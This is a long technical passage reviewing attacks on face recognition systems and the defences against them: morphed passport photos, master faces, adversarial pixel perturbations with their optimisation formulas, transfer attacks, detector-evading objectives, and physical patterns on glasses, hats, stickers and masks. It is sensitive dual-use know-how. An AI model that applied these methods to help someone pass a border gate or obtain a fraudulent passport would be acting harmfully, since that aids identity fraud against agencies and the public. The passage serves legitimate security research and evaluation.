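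Real morphs can work very well, and they don't have to lie exactly halfway. The next table gives scores from Idemia 011, an algorithm Grother used in both his talks. For every pair, fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score as high.

| Photos compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Two identical twins | 9,397 |
| John Lennon, about five years apart | 6,804 |
| A morph and one of the people in it | 6,458 |
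| NIST scientist Mei Ngan and her sister | 4,883 |
| The same morph and the other person in it | 4,215 |

The twins scored higher than Lennon did against himself. These are single examples, but a threshold low enough to accept Lennon and the sisters' legitimate old photos of similar quality could not reliably reject scores as high as the twins'.

The main worry about morphs is passport fraud. In some countries applicants supply their own photo, often as a print that the passport office scans. An accomplice with a clean record can apply with a morph of themselves and a wanted person. The official sees a reasonable likeness and issues a genuine passport, which the accomplice or the wanted person can then use. *The Magic Passport*, by Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni, described the attack in 2014. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH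 4B*, point out that free phone apps can now make morphs, and that a morph is hardest to spot when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race. Nobody knows how common morphs are. Border and immigration staff found the known cases through their ordinary work.

More accurate face recognition has done little to reduce vulnerability to morphs, which NIST measures as the share of morphs that match both people at a false match rate of one in 10,000. In May 2026 Ngan presented results for algorithms from Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, the algorithms' miss rates on ordinary photos had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. The geometry would lead us to expect this if developers have mostly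 trained their networks to tolerate changes in one person's appearance. NIST hopes that progress in telling twins apart would also make morphs less effective.

Franco, at the same workshop, was slightly more hopeful. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that her early results show recognition systems getting better at handling morphs, though the attacks are also changing. Her measure, from a 2025 international standard, counts how many photos of the people involved match the morph, and on how many systems. The two findings may differ because they come from different measures and morphs.

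### Detecting a morph

A passport office usually has only the submitted photo, so it is limited to single-image detectors. These look for traces of blending, such as a doubled edge around the iris, odd nostrils or a sudden change in skin texture. A border gate also has a live photo, so it can use a differential detector, which compares the two faces and treats an unusually large difference as a sign of a morph.

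In 2020, neither kind of morph detector was ready for use. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photos. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own method. Detectors did worse on photos that had been printed and scanned, and most then flagged genuine photos as morphs too.

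The table shows more recent results. The 2025 figures come from NIST and the 2026 figure from Ngan's presentation.

| Detector | Morphs caught | Genuine photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, familiar morphing software (2025) | up to 100% | 1% |
| Single image, unfamiliar software (2025) | can fall well below 40% | not stated |
| Differential, best cases across several kinds of software (2025) | 72% to 90% | not stated |
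| A leading differential detector (2026) | about 72% | 1% |

A single-image detector learns the traces that particular programs leave, so a new program can defeat it. NIST recently added morphs from two diffusion-based image generators to its tests, and unfamiliar methods remain a problem. Differential detectors cope better because most of them use face recognition to compare identities instead of looking for flaws in one image. Grother reported in 2025 that secunet_003, a differential detector from the German company secunet, found four in five morphs while wrongly flagging one in 200 genuine photos. That looks better than the 2026 figure, but the sets of morphs may differ.

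Differential detectors face the same trade-off. They tend to miss a morph of two people who look alike, because it differs little from either of them. They also raise false alarms when ageing has made a genuine passport photo differ from its owner's live face. In the earlier example, a morph of two strangers lay 45 degrees from Ana, while her own ten-year-old photo lay farther away, at 50 degrees.

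False alarms also matter because morphs are probably rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 travellers carry a morphed passport. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and flags 1% of genuine photos would catch about 7 of the 10 and send about 1,000 honest travellers to an officer. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged travellers would have a morph. Ngan has suggested running detectors in the background first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. NIST's *FATE MORPH* now ranks detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would still send about 300 honest travellers to an officer in this example.

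A gate that adds a morph detector will reject more people. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency could compensate by making the face match slightly less strict, but it would then accept more ordinary impostors. They prefer to keep morphs out of passports by having staff, or a tamper-proof booth, take the photo. To find morphs already in circulation, a passport office can search its database when somebody renews a passport. If the photo scores highly against two different people, it may be a morph.

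### Faces meant to match many people

In 2020 Huy Nguyen and colleagues proposed "master faces", artificial faces each designed to match as many people as possible, so that an attacker could get into an account without knowing what its owner looks like. To make one, the attacker uses an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a face. A program tries many lists, keeps the ones whose faces match the most people, varies them slightly and repeats.

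Ron Shmelkin, Tal Friedlander and Lior Wolf reported in 2021 that fewer than ten such faces could match more than 40% of the people in the LFW photo collection, on each of three well-known recognition networks.

Geometry makes that result surprising if the networks separate people well. When k people's embeddings are all at right angles, the scores of any one image against them obey:

s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ² ≤ 1

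With a threshold of 0.50, each match uses up at least 0.25 of that total, so one image can match at most four of them. A master face can match many more only if their embeddings are crowded together. For example, if every pair of strangers scored 0.25 against each other, one image in the middle could score at least 0.50 against all of them. Crowding is more likely in LFW because the sample is unbalanced. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 77.5% of its images show men.

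Later work did not support the broader threat. In 2022, Philipp Terhörst and colleagues tested master faces on six newer networks and on larger, more varied collections of photos. Master faces built with one network and tried on another matched about as often as photos of ordinary strangers. An attacker would therefore need the target network itself, or something very close to it. Even then, each master face could match only a limited number of people if the network's embeddings were well spread out.

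## Digital adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a photo, too slight to notice, that can move a face's embedding towards a second person's. A morph has a similar effect but visibly blends two faces. To make a perturbation, an attacker calculates how the network responds to each pixel. The attacker also needs control of the image file, such as a selfie uploaded to an app, a photo submitted for an identity document or one posted online. Attacks that must work through a camera need bolder patterns.

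### How tiny changes add up

An image of 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 37,632 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose Ana's live photo scores 0.70 against her passport photo, the threshold for a match is 0.40, and changing any one number by 1 moves the score by 0.00001. An attacker who changes every number by 1, always in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by about 0.38 in total, to 0.32, so the system no longer matches Ana with her passport.

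Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because about half would raise the score and half would lower it. The typical net change would be 0.00001 × √37,632, or about 0.002, which is nearly 200 times smaller than the change from calculated noise. A face recognition system can therefore handle ordinary camera noise in a photo but fail on much fainter noise calculated to change the score.

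In a real network, some pixels affect the output far more than others, and their effects shift as the image changes. Attackers therefore alter the image in many small steps and recalculate the effects after each one.

### Evasion and impersonation as optimisation

An attacker starts from a photo x and looks for an altered version x′. To evade a match with a stored photo of themselves, r, they solve:

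minimise S(x′, r)

To impersonate a victim whose stored photo is v, they solve:

maximise S(x′, v)

Both searches have the same limit:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

S is the similarity score between two photos. The index i runs over all the pixel values, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any of them. Many studies set ε to 8 grey levels, a change that is hard to notice. Others limit the root-mean-square change over the whole image.

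The usual method for both problems, projected gradient descent, repeats this update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + d · α · sign(∇S(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and d is −1 for evasion and +1 for impersonation. The gradient ∇S lists how fast the score would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. The sign function reduces each entry to +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value that affects the score moves by the same step size α. The projection Π returns any value past the limit to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. With ε = 8 and α = 1.2, for example, a pixel value of 100 that keeps moving up reaches 107.2 after six steps. The seventh step would take it to 108.4, so the projection sets it to 108.

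The method predates its use on faces. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made the first adversarial examples for deep networks, using a slower search for the smallest change that would fool the network. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single step of size ε was often enough, as Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra recount in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). Later versions take many steps, and some add momentum, so that each step also follows the average direction of earlier ones.

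### Attacking an embedding instead of a label

Most early research was on attacking classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels such as "cat" and "lorry". A classifier has one output per label, and the attacker tries to raise a wrong label's output above the right one's. A face recognition network in use has no output for any particular person, because the developer discards the centres that represent people in the training set once training ends. The attacker therefore needs a reference photo, and alters the input image to move the network's output towards or away from the output for that photo. This lets them target anybody whose photo they have, including people who were not in the training set.

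Some attacks therefore had to change. One strong method, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, searches for the smallest successful change but uses the classifier's outputs to judge success. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, rewrote it for embeddings. With τ as the threshold, their version for evasion amounts to minimising:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( S(x′, r) − τ, 0 )

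The first term measures the size of the change. The second is a penalty that is zero when the score is at or below the threshold, and the constant c sets their relative weight.

The operator's threshold also determines whether an attack succeeds, so an altered photo can fool one customer of a supplier but not another. Many studies use loose thresholds. *SIDeR* (2026), for instance, sets them at an FMR of 1%, which gives a score of 0.167 (an angle of about 80 degrees) for a network called IR152 and 0.409 (about 66 degrees) for FaceNet. Two strangers' embeddings are typically about 90 degrees apart, so an impersonator needs to move theirs by only 10 to 24 degrees. A border gate with an FMR of one in a million would require a much larger move. Tests at loose thresholds therefore make impersonation look easier, and evasion harder, than they would be at a strict gate.

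An attack's success rate means little without a baseline, because some unaltered photos also pass as the target person. In the tests for *Adv-TGD* (2026), they did so in 4.3% of attempts on average, and in 13.6% for one combination of network and photo collection.

### The RobFR benchmark

Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested 15 ordinary face recognition networks, nine defended versions and two commercial services. They mainly used pairs from LFW and set each network's threshold at the value that classified the most pairs correctly.

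An attacker with full access to the network needed to make only tiny changes. For each network, Yang and colleagues found the smallest limit ε at which an attack succeeded on each pair, and took the median. When the attack used the repeated update without momentum, the median ranged from 1.1 to 1.8 grey levels for evasion and from 0.8 to 1.4 for impersonation. Image files normally store whole numbers, so in practice this means a change of one or two levels. ArcFace and CosFace, among the most accurate methods of the time, were hardly more resistant than the rest. Yang and colleagues found that the network's architecture mattered more than its loss function, and that larger networks resisted better, but the differences were fractions of a grey level, too small to protect against an attacker with this access.

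Impersonation is usually harder than dodging, but it needed the smaller change on 14 of the 15 networks, probably because of the match thresholds. ArcFace's threshold corresponded to a cosine similarity of about 0.28, or an angle of 73 degrees. Two strangers' embeddings are typically about 90 degrees apart, so an impersonation attack had to reduce the angle by only about 17 degrees. Many genuine pairs would have had to move further than that to stop matching.

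### Why attackers depend on transfer

Suppliers keep their networks secret, so an outsider can rarely calculate the gradient. An attacker can try to estimate it by submitting slightly different photos and watching the results, but this takes many queries, and an airport gate or a banking app can cut people off after a few failures. The alternative is to design the perturbation on a public network, known as the surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. For a deployed system, how often attacks transfer matters more than how easily an attacker with full access could fool the network.

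Transfer is possible because networks trained for the same task learn to use some of the same features, but it often fails because they weigh those features differently. Yang and colleagues found that different face recognition networks rely most on different parts of the same face, so an attack can make all its changes in an area that has little effect on the target's output. They therefore covered four small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks at each step of the attack, which spread the changes over more of the face and improved transfer.

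Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, extended this idea. As an attack progresses, the surrogate starts to rely on parts of the face that the attack has not yet disrupted. Their method records which internal features mattered at each step, adds the records together and attacks all those features at once. The table compares the standard momentum attack with their method plus random image resizing. They used 3,000 pairs from LFW, an ε of 8 and ten steps.

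| Surrogate → target | Evasion, standard | Evasion, improved | Impersonation, standard | Impersonation, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet → ArcFace | 45.4% | 67.7% | 23.9% | 41.5% |
| ArcFace → FaceNet | 61.6% | 73.5% | 29.9% | 37.4% |
| MobileFace → ResNet50 | 89.4% | 97.0% | 82.3% | 89.0% |
| CosFace-IR → ArcFace-IR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The last two networks share an architecture but use different loss functions, and attacks made on one almost always worked on the other. FaceNet and ArcFace differ in both architecture and loss function, and even the improved attack failed at most impersonation attempts between them. Evasion worked much more often than impersonation on these dissimilar pairs, and it is an easier goal because the altered face doesn't have to match a specific person.

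Attack success also depends on the perturbation limit, ε. When Li and Shao halved ε to 4, the success rate of the standard attack from MobileFace on ResNet50 fell from 89.4% to 31.3% for evasion and from 82.3% to 42.6% for impersonation. Attackers can recover some of this loss by using several surrogates. With three surrogates instead of one, the improved attack's success rate against MobileNet-V2 rose from 52.6% to 68.3% for evasion and from 47.8% to 68.7% for impersonation.

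Attackers can also make extra surrogates themselves. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), Zhou, Yin and colleagues trained further copies of their surrogate, some from its existing weights and some from random ones, and saved versions along the way. The attack has to fool all these versions together. At each step, they also disturb the versions' internal features in the direction that makes the attack harder, so that the resulting perturbation depends less on the quirks of any one network. The table gives their success rates for impersonation on LFW, with MobileFace as the surrogate, an ε of 10 and an FMR of one in 1,000.

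| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one surrogate | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| With random resizing | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| Many versions of the surrogate | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| Many versions, with disturbed features | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

A low success rate shows only how well one attack works, and a better attack can appear within a year or two. An operator who had tested IR152 or FaceNet against the standard attack alone would have wrongly thought it fairly safe. IRSE50 failed nearly three quarters of the time even against the simplest attack, so the choice of surrogate and target models can matter as much as the choice of attack.

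Rosberg, Englund and colleagues used stricter thresholds in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (September 2026). They attacked software that anonymises photos by giving people new faces. The software uses an ArcFace embedding to choose a fake identity some distance from the real one, so if an attack shifts the embedding, the new face may still resemble the real person. They checked how often six recognition networks matched the anonymised face with the original, and averaged the results over ten kinds of attack.

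| Network used to make the attack | FMR of 1 in 1,000 | FMR of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ArcFace (the network in the software) | 20.1% | 7.3% |
| ElasticFace | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| ResNet50 trained on everyday objects | 1.8% | 0.2% |

ElasticFace, like ArcFace, separates people by angle, and attacks made on it transferred moderately well. Rosberg and colleagues take the last row as evidence that attacks can transfer even from a network trained for another task. This evidence is weak because they did not compare the attacks with random perturbations of the same strength, and because more than half of the matches in that row at the looser setting came from one of the six test networks.

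### Tests on commercial services

Public networks are convenient targets, but banks and border agencies buy other systems. Zhou and colleagues, *Adv-TGD*, *SIDeR* and *DiffAttack* (2026) all report results on IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Using the same networks makes methods easy to compare, but years of testing on these four may have favoured methods that happen to suit them.

RobFR included face services from Microsoft and Tencent. Yang and colleagues did not know the services' networks or training data, so they made adversarial examples on four public networks, with an ε of 8, and submitted those. Microsoft's service failed to match 76.7% of the evasion images with the right person and accepted 65.0% of the impersonation images. Tencent's service resisted better. The researchers had again chosen the thresholds that worked best on LFW, and a customer with a stricter threshold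 would have seen fewer impersonations and more evasions. The results show that attacks could transfer to commercial software in 2020, but the tests are too old to show how either company's current product would perform.

The 2026 studies mostly generate a new version of the face instead, changing make-up or other features without limiting how much each pixel can change. *DiffAttack* reports better transfer than earlier methods on three of the four public networks at an FMR of 1%, and also tests the Chinese service Face++. *Flux-Guard* (2026) tests Face++ and Aliyun.

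Both *Flux-Guard* and *SIDeR* evaluate their methods on commercial services by the average confidence score the services return. This average can rise without any more photos reaching the threshold for a match. For example, if ten photos each go from a score of 20 to 60 and the service accepts a match at 70, the average triples but every attack still fails. The results show that a method influences the services, but an operator would need to know the share of attempts that passed a stated threshold.

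Both methods are meant to protect privacy. Users alter their photos before posting them so that face recognition software matches the photos to someone else. These users are in a weaker position than an ordinary attacker, such as a fraudster, who can revise a photo until it works and needs to succeed only once. A posted photo stays the same while recognition software improves, and a single unprotected photo elsewhere may be enough to identify the user.

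### How cropping and resizing weaken an attack

Most tests use the same cropped face for the attack and the target. In a real system, the attacker may not know which detector crops the face or how the software shrinks it. A perturbation calculated for one crop then reaches the network shifted and rescaled, so its changes are no longer in the intended places.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* by using the same ArcFace network to make and test the attacks. They altered 3,000 high-resolution photos of 300 celebrities with three evasion attacks, seven detectors and four resizing methods, then compared the results with unaltered photos of the same people. The table gives success rates for LowKey, an attack designed to protect photos posted online.

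| Detector used to make the attack | System uses MTCNN | System uses RetinaFace | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 66% | 96% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Dlib | 53% | 48% | 23% | 100% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 53% | 22% | 80% |

The attack nearly always worked when the attacker and the target system used the same face detector. MTCNN and RetinaFace draw similar boxes, so attacks prepared with one worked almost as well with the other. With other pairs of detectors, the success rate fell as low as 22%, even though the attacker had prepared for the exact recognition network in use. In the case that Croft and colleagues analysed, the overlap between the two detectors' boxes explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

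These success rates are hard to compare across detectors because Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each one, at a loose FMR of 5%. When LowKey used MTCNN, the altered photos had an average similarity score of 0.56 against the originals in a system with Dlib, and 0.39 in one with OpenCV. Lower scores should make evasion easier, yet the attack succeeded 96% of the time with Dlib and 66% with OpenCV, so Dlib's threshold must have been much higher. Some of the attack's success with Dlib may reflect how poorly ArcFace works with Dlib's crops. The similarity scores are better evidence, and they also show that the attack is much weaker when the detectors differ, since the average was −0.58 when LowKey and the system both used MTCNN.

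The resizing method made little difference, with one exception. The momentum attack barely changed the scores when it was prepared with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps single pixels instead of averaging them. This was true even in a system that resized photos the same way.

The perturbation can also disturb the detector. In their main experiment, Croft and colleagues cropped each altered photo with the box from the original. When they ran the MTCNN detector again on the altered photos, as a real system would, the new box overlapped the old one by 93% to 94%, and LowKey's average score rose from −0.58 to −0.30. An unaltered photo would score 1 against itself, so the drop that the attack caused shrank by about 18%, from 1.58 to 1.30, without any change of software.

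An attacker can allow for this by averaging the gradient over several detectors and sizes at each step. This raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90% when the attack started from MTCNN and the system used OpenCV. But the attack used the same set of detectors as the tests, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work against an unfamiliar one. It is also unclear how visible the changes were. The stated limits were 8 and 12 grey levels, but the reported image quality of 12.5 decibels implies a typical change of about 60, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

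### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to attack the network during training. The developer looks for the network weights w that minimise the average, over all training photos x, of:

max L(x + η; w), with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

L is the training loss and η is the perturbation. As in ARoFace, the program searches for the most harmful changes before each weight update, but here it changes pixel values instead of the alignment.

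Yang and colleagues trained six networks in this way with an ε of 8. With full access to these networks, an attacker needed a median change of about 10 to 13 grey levels, compared with one or two for ordinary networks. This fairly tested the defence against an attacker who knew of it, because the defence is in the weights and the gradient therefore reflects it. The protection was weaker when they limited the root-mean-square change instead, as the attacker then needed only about three times as much change as for ordinary networks.

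The networks also became worse at recognising faces. They classified 85% to 91% of unaltered LFW pairs correctly, compared with 98.2% to 99.7% for the ordinary networks, and LFW is an easy test by the standards of a border gate. Accuracy probably fell because some of the faint details that distinguish similar people are no stronger than the changes the networks learned to ignore. The small training set may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues used CASIA-WebFace, which has half a million photos of 10,000 people. Adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, because it runs nine attack steps for every adjustment of the weights.

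Attacks have also improved since then. Zhou and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded against four adversarially trained networks in 43% to 72% of attempts, even though they developed it on an ordinary MobileFace model and did not adapt it to the defence. Adversarial training still cut the attack's success rate on FaceNet from 90.8% to 42.6%.

Recent work tries to reduce training time by starting from a trained network. *StyleAT* (2026) fine-tunes one to stay accurate on ordinary photos while resisting both visible changes of style and faint perturbations. It uses weakened attacks with only a few steps because the strongest ones would make training too slow.

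Rosberg and colleagues fine-tuned the ArcFace network in the anonymisation software on a mixture of attacks. At an FMR of one in 1,000, this cut the leakage from attacks made on ArcFace from 20.1% to 10.7%. The effect on ordinary recognition was negligible at looser thresholds, but at an FMR of one in 100,000 the share of genuine pairs that the network missed in one collection rose from 10.9% to 16.6%, although the researchers describe the effect as negligible overall. The increase may not matter in software that hides identities, but a border agency would have to send about 50% more travellers to an officer.

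### Filtering, purification and detection

Other defences alter the image instead of the network. Adversarial noise often changes sharply from one pixel to the next, so blurring or compressing the photo can remove much of it. When Rosberg and colleagues blurred images slightly before passing them to the fine-tuned network, leakage at an FMR of one in 100,000 fell almost to zero for the three surrogates they tried. Blur suits anonymisation software because the software uses the blurred copy only to compute the embedding, so the finished picture stays sharp. In ordinary face recognition, blurring every photo would also remove detail that the network needs to tell people apart.

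Rosberg and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the blur, and left that to future work. Such an attacker could account for the filter by maximising S(blur(x′), v) instead of S(x′, v). LowKey already does something similar by optimising the photo and a blurred copy together, so that the attack survives smoothing.

RobFR shows that the choice of attack can greatly affect how well a filter appears to work. Yang and colleagues tested JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of grey levels, and random resizing with padding. JPEG compression appeared to help against the repeated gradient attack, which needed a median change of 2.8 grey levels for evasion. Against the modified Carlini and Wagner attack, the median root-mean-square change was only 0.75 levels, within the range for undefended networks (0.54 to 0.85). Random resizing raised it to 1.86. Yang and colleagues do not say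 whether they adapted their attacks to these filters, so a better-informed attacker might need even smaller changes.

A detector is a second network trained to tell altered photos from genuine ones. Purification is meant to remove the perturbation and restore the original image. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that some systems combine the two and purify only the photos the detector flags, because purifying every photo would also change genuine ones and cause more false rejections.

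How well a detector catches existing attacks is a poor guide to its value against someone who knows it is there. If that person can obtain or imitate the detector, they can add its output to the search. With D(x′) as the detector's estimate that the photo is an attack, and λ as a weight, an evader would minimise:

S(x′, r) + λ · D(x′)

The attacker then searches for a photo that avoids both the match and the alarm. This is harder than avoiding the match alone, and may require a more visible change. But if the system purifies only flagged photos, a photo that passes the detector reaches the recognition network unpurified.

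## Adversarial patterns worn or shown to the camera

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to put the pattern in front of the camera, for example on glasses, a hat, a mask, the skin or a screen. The faint changes used in digital attacks are lost in this process. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled a network by changing the pixels of a face in a photo by an average of 1.7 grey levels, but printing and scanning a pattern shifted its colours by an average of about 23 levels. Physical attacks therefore use bold patterns that cover only part of the face and are visible to anyone nearby.

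Printing the pattern introduces errors, and so does photographing it. Light from one side changes the colours unevenly. When the wearer turns, the pattern looks narrower and may partly disappear, and when they step back, it covers fewer pixels. The camera adjusts the exposure and compresses the image, and the software then crops, aligns and shrinks the face. A pattern calculated for one photo therefore reaches the network in a different form in the next.

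### Averaging over simulated conditions

The usual remedy is to look for a pattern that works fairly well in many conditions instead of perfectly in one. A program draws the pattern onto photos of the wearer, varies the light, angle and position, and searches for the pattern p that solves:

minimise the average of S( R(x, p, t), r ) over all x and t

Here x is a photo of the wearer, t is a set of simulated conditions, R(x, p, t) is the resulting picture, S is the similarity score and r is the wearer's stored photo. For impersonation, the program instead maximises the average score against the victim's photo. This method is called expectation over transformation. Komkov and Petiushko (2019) describe it in *AdvHat* as the most successful way to make adversarial examples for the real world.

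The scores in this example are invented, and the threshold for a match is 0.40.

| Pattern | Original photo | Dimmer light | Head turned | Farther away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated for one photo | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Calculated for the average | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first pattern works better than the second in the photo it was made for, but it fails in the other three conditions. The second prevents a match in all four.

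Averaging helps a pattern work only under conditions that the simulation reproduces well. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) tested patterned glasses in light that ranged from a dim corridor to a bright shop. For one wearer, the glasses evaded recognition in 88% of video frames when the simulation had included changes in light and in 40% when it had not. With so little data, the difference could be due to chance.

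### Glasses, hats, stickers and make-up

The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) credits the 2016 adversarial glasses with establishing the basic approach for physical attacks on face recognition. Three of the researchers wore them in a windowless room, at a fixed distance from the camera. They attacked two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Evasion succeeded in 80% to 100% of the images of each wearer, and impersonation in 16% to 100%.

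The 2018 study again had three wearers, but it used four networks and a program that generated more realistic eyeglass frames. On average, evasion succeeded in 97% of video frames and impersonation in 68%. The impersonation figure overstates the attack's success because the team tried another target when one failed, up to four in all. It falls to 37% when only video frames that passed a stricter threshold are counted.

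Komkov and Petiushko put a printed sticker on a hat and tested it against ArcFace on ten people aged 5 to 36. They compared each person's similarity score with the score for the same hat without the sticker, so the hat can't explain the difference. In most cases the sticker lowered the score by more than 0.5, and only one person still scored above 0.2. The sticker also lowered scores on other networks, but by less.

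Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, introduced FaceAdv, which places several small stickers on the face. They tested it with ten volunteers against systems built on ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet. At half a metre from the camera, evasion succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts, depending on the system. Impersonation succeeded in 4% to 54% of attempts, compared with 63% to 95% when the stickers were added digitally.

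Shen and colleagues also tried the 2018 glasses method on the same three systems. Evasion succeeded in 50% to 63% of attempts, and no impersonation succeeded. They had an interest in showing that their own method was better, but they first checked that their version of the glasses worked on the older kind of network used in 2018. As with digital attacks, success on one network evidently does not reliably predict success on another.

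*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) improved the simulation of changes in pose and light by using a three-dimensional model of the face. In tests with five volunteers, glasses designed with the model worked better under real changes than glasses designed without it. By 2021 other researchers were also using computers to design make-up, mostly for impersonation, but it has been hard to make this work outside the laboratory.

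### How head movement affects an attack

Shen and colleagues tested FaceAdv with the head in five positions. The table gives the success rates for impersonation. The paper's labels for left and right are inconsistent, so the table separates the two sides without identifying which is which.

| Head position | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 4% | 29% | 54% |
| Turned 20 degrees to one side | 0% | 17% | 17% |
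| Turned 20 degrees to the other side | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Raised 20 degrees | 13% | 42% | 17% |
| Lowered 20 degrees | 8% | 25% | 46% |

Ordinary movement can weaken an attack, most clearly on FaceNet, where impersonation was less successful in every position other than facing the camera. Turning to one side reduced success on all three systems, but turning to the other side made the attack on ArcFace much more successful. Shen and colleagues explain that most of the stickers for ArcFace were on one side of the face, so one turn hid them and the other brought them towards the camera.

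Movement did little to prevent evasion, which still succeeded in at least 75% of attempts in every position. We would expect this because turning the head also lowers the wearer's score against their own stored photo. When an impersonator turns their head, however, their embedding tends to move away from the victim's.

These percentages probably describe very few cases. Shen and colleagues say they analysed thousands of video frames, but all the impersonation rates are close to multiples of 1/24. That would fit eight wearers with three targets each, with each wearer-target pair counted once. If so, impersonation on ArcFace succeeded for one pair when the wearer faced the camera and for seven when the wearer's head was turned to the side that worked better for the attack.

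Head movement had similarly mixed effects on the 2018 glasses. On one type of network, turning or nodding the head by 10 degrees cut the odds of success by about half, but on the other type, a 10-degree nod roughly tripled the odds. As distance increased from 30 to 70 centimetres, FaceAdv's success rate at evading ArcFace fell from 88% to 38%, but its success rate against CosFace and FaceNet stayed at 100%.

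### The pattern or the covering

Anything worn on the face hides part of it, so a test needs to show that the pattern impairs recognition more than a plain object of the same size. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan et al., 2021) made this comparison with 30 people. Each person walked along a corridor seven times, wearing a different mask or no mask each time, past a network camera connected to an ArcFace system. The system's threshold gave an FMR of 1%.

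| Worn on the face | Frames in which the system recognised the person |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Mask printed with the lower half of a man's face | 30.9% |
| Mask printed with the lower half of a woman's face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.6% |

Covering the face with a plain mask lowered the rate by 22 percentage points. Random colours made no further difference, so a busy design is not enough. Printing part of somebody else's face on the mask lowered the rate by another 22 to 25 points, and the computed pattern on fabric lowered it by 23 to 25 more. About two thirds of the total drop came from what was on the mask, and the printed face, which needed no computation, accounted for about half of that.

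The difference was much larger when Zolfi and colleagues counted people instead of frames. The system identified a person only if it recognised them in seven out of ten successive frames. It identified at least 25 of the 30 people in each of the ordinary and face-print masks, but only one in the adversarial fabric mask. It failed to recognise people in face-print masks in most frames, but nearly everyone wearing one passed through a stretch of the corridor where it recognised them often enough to identify them.

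In a further test, Zolfi and colleagues digitally replaced the adversarial mask with a plain blue one in the recorded frames. The recognition rate rose from 5.7% to 57.3%, about the same as for people who had physically worn a blue mask. This is strong evidence that the pattern caused the failures. The same replacement could also serve as a defence if the system can detect the mask and find its edges.

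The team designed the pattern for the ArcFace network used in the corridor system, and this choice favours the attack. But the pattern had a similar effect when they ran the recorded faces through other networks. A stricter threshold would probably narrow the gap between the adversarial and ordinary masks, because more people in ordinary masks would also go unrecognised.

Without such a comparison, a high success rate is hard to interpret. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) filmed ten people walking towards a camera with a patch on their foreheads. ArcFace, the network used to design the patch, misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet misidentified them in 92% to 99%, although it was not used in the design.

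Kaznacheev and colleagues report controls only for digitally added patches. On LFW photos, a plain grey rectangle defeated ArcFace in 2% of cases and FaceNet in 16%. An image of another person's forehead defeated them in 6% and 68% of cases, and the computed pattern did so in 81% and 86%. The pattern clearly mattered for ArcFace, but FaceNet was nearly as vulnerable to the forehead image. The computed pattern may therefore contribute little to the very high rates for FaceNet on video. The paper also gives results for outdoor daylight, but its list of limitations describes the test as indoor.

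For *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026), designers thought of 120 ways to avoid recognition without any computing knowledge, then developed seven disguises from the ideas that worked in the laboratory. Fourteen people wore them in a corridor, in a hall and at a control gate. The software performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, so it is hard to attribute a missed match there to a disguise. A larger test with 39 people used only the gate. Some of the results contradicted earlier papers, and Petrelli and colleagues conclude that the computed pattern matters more than the object that carries it.

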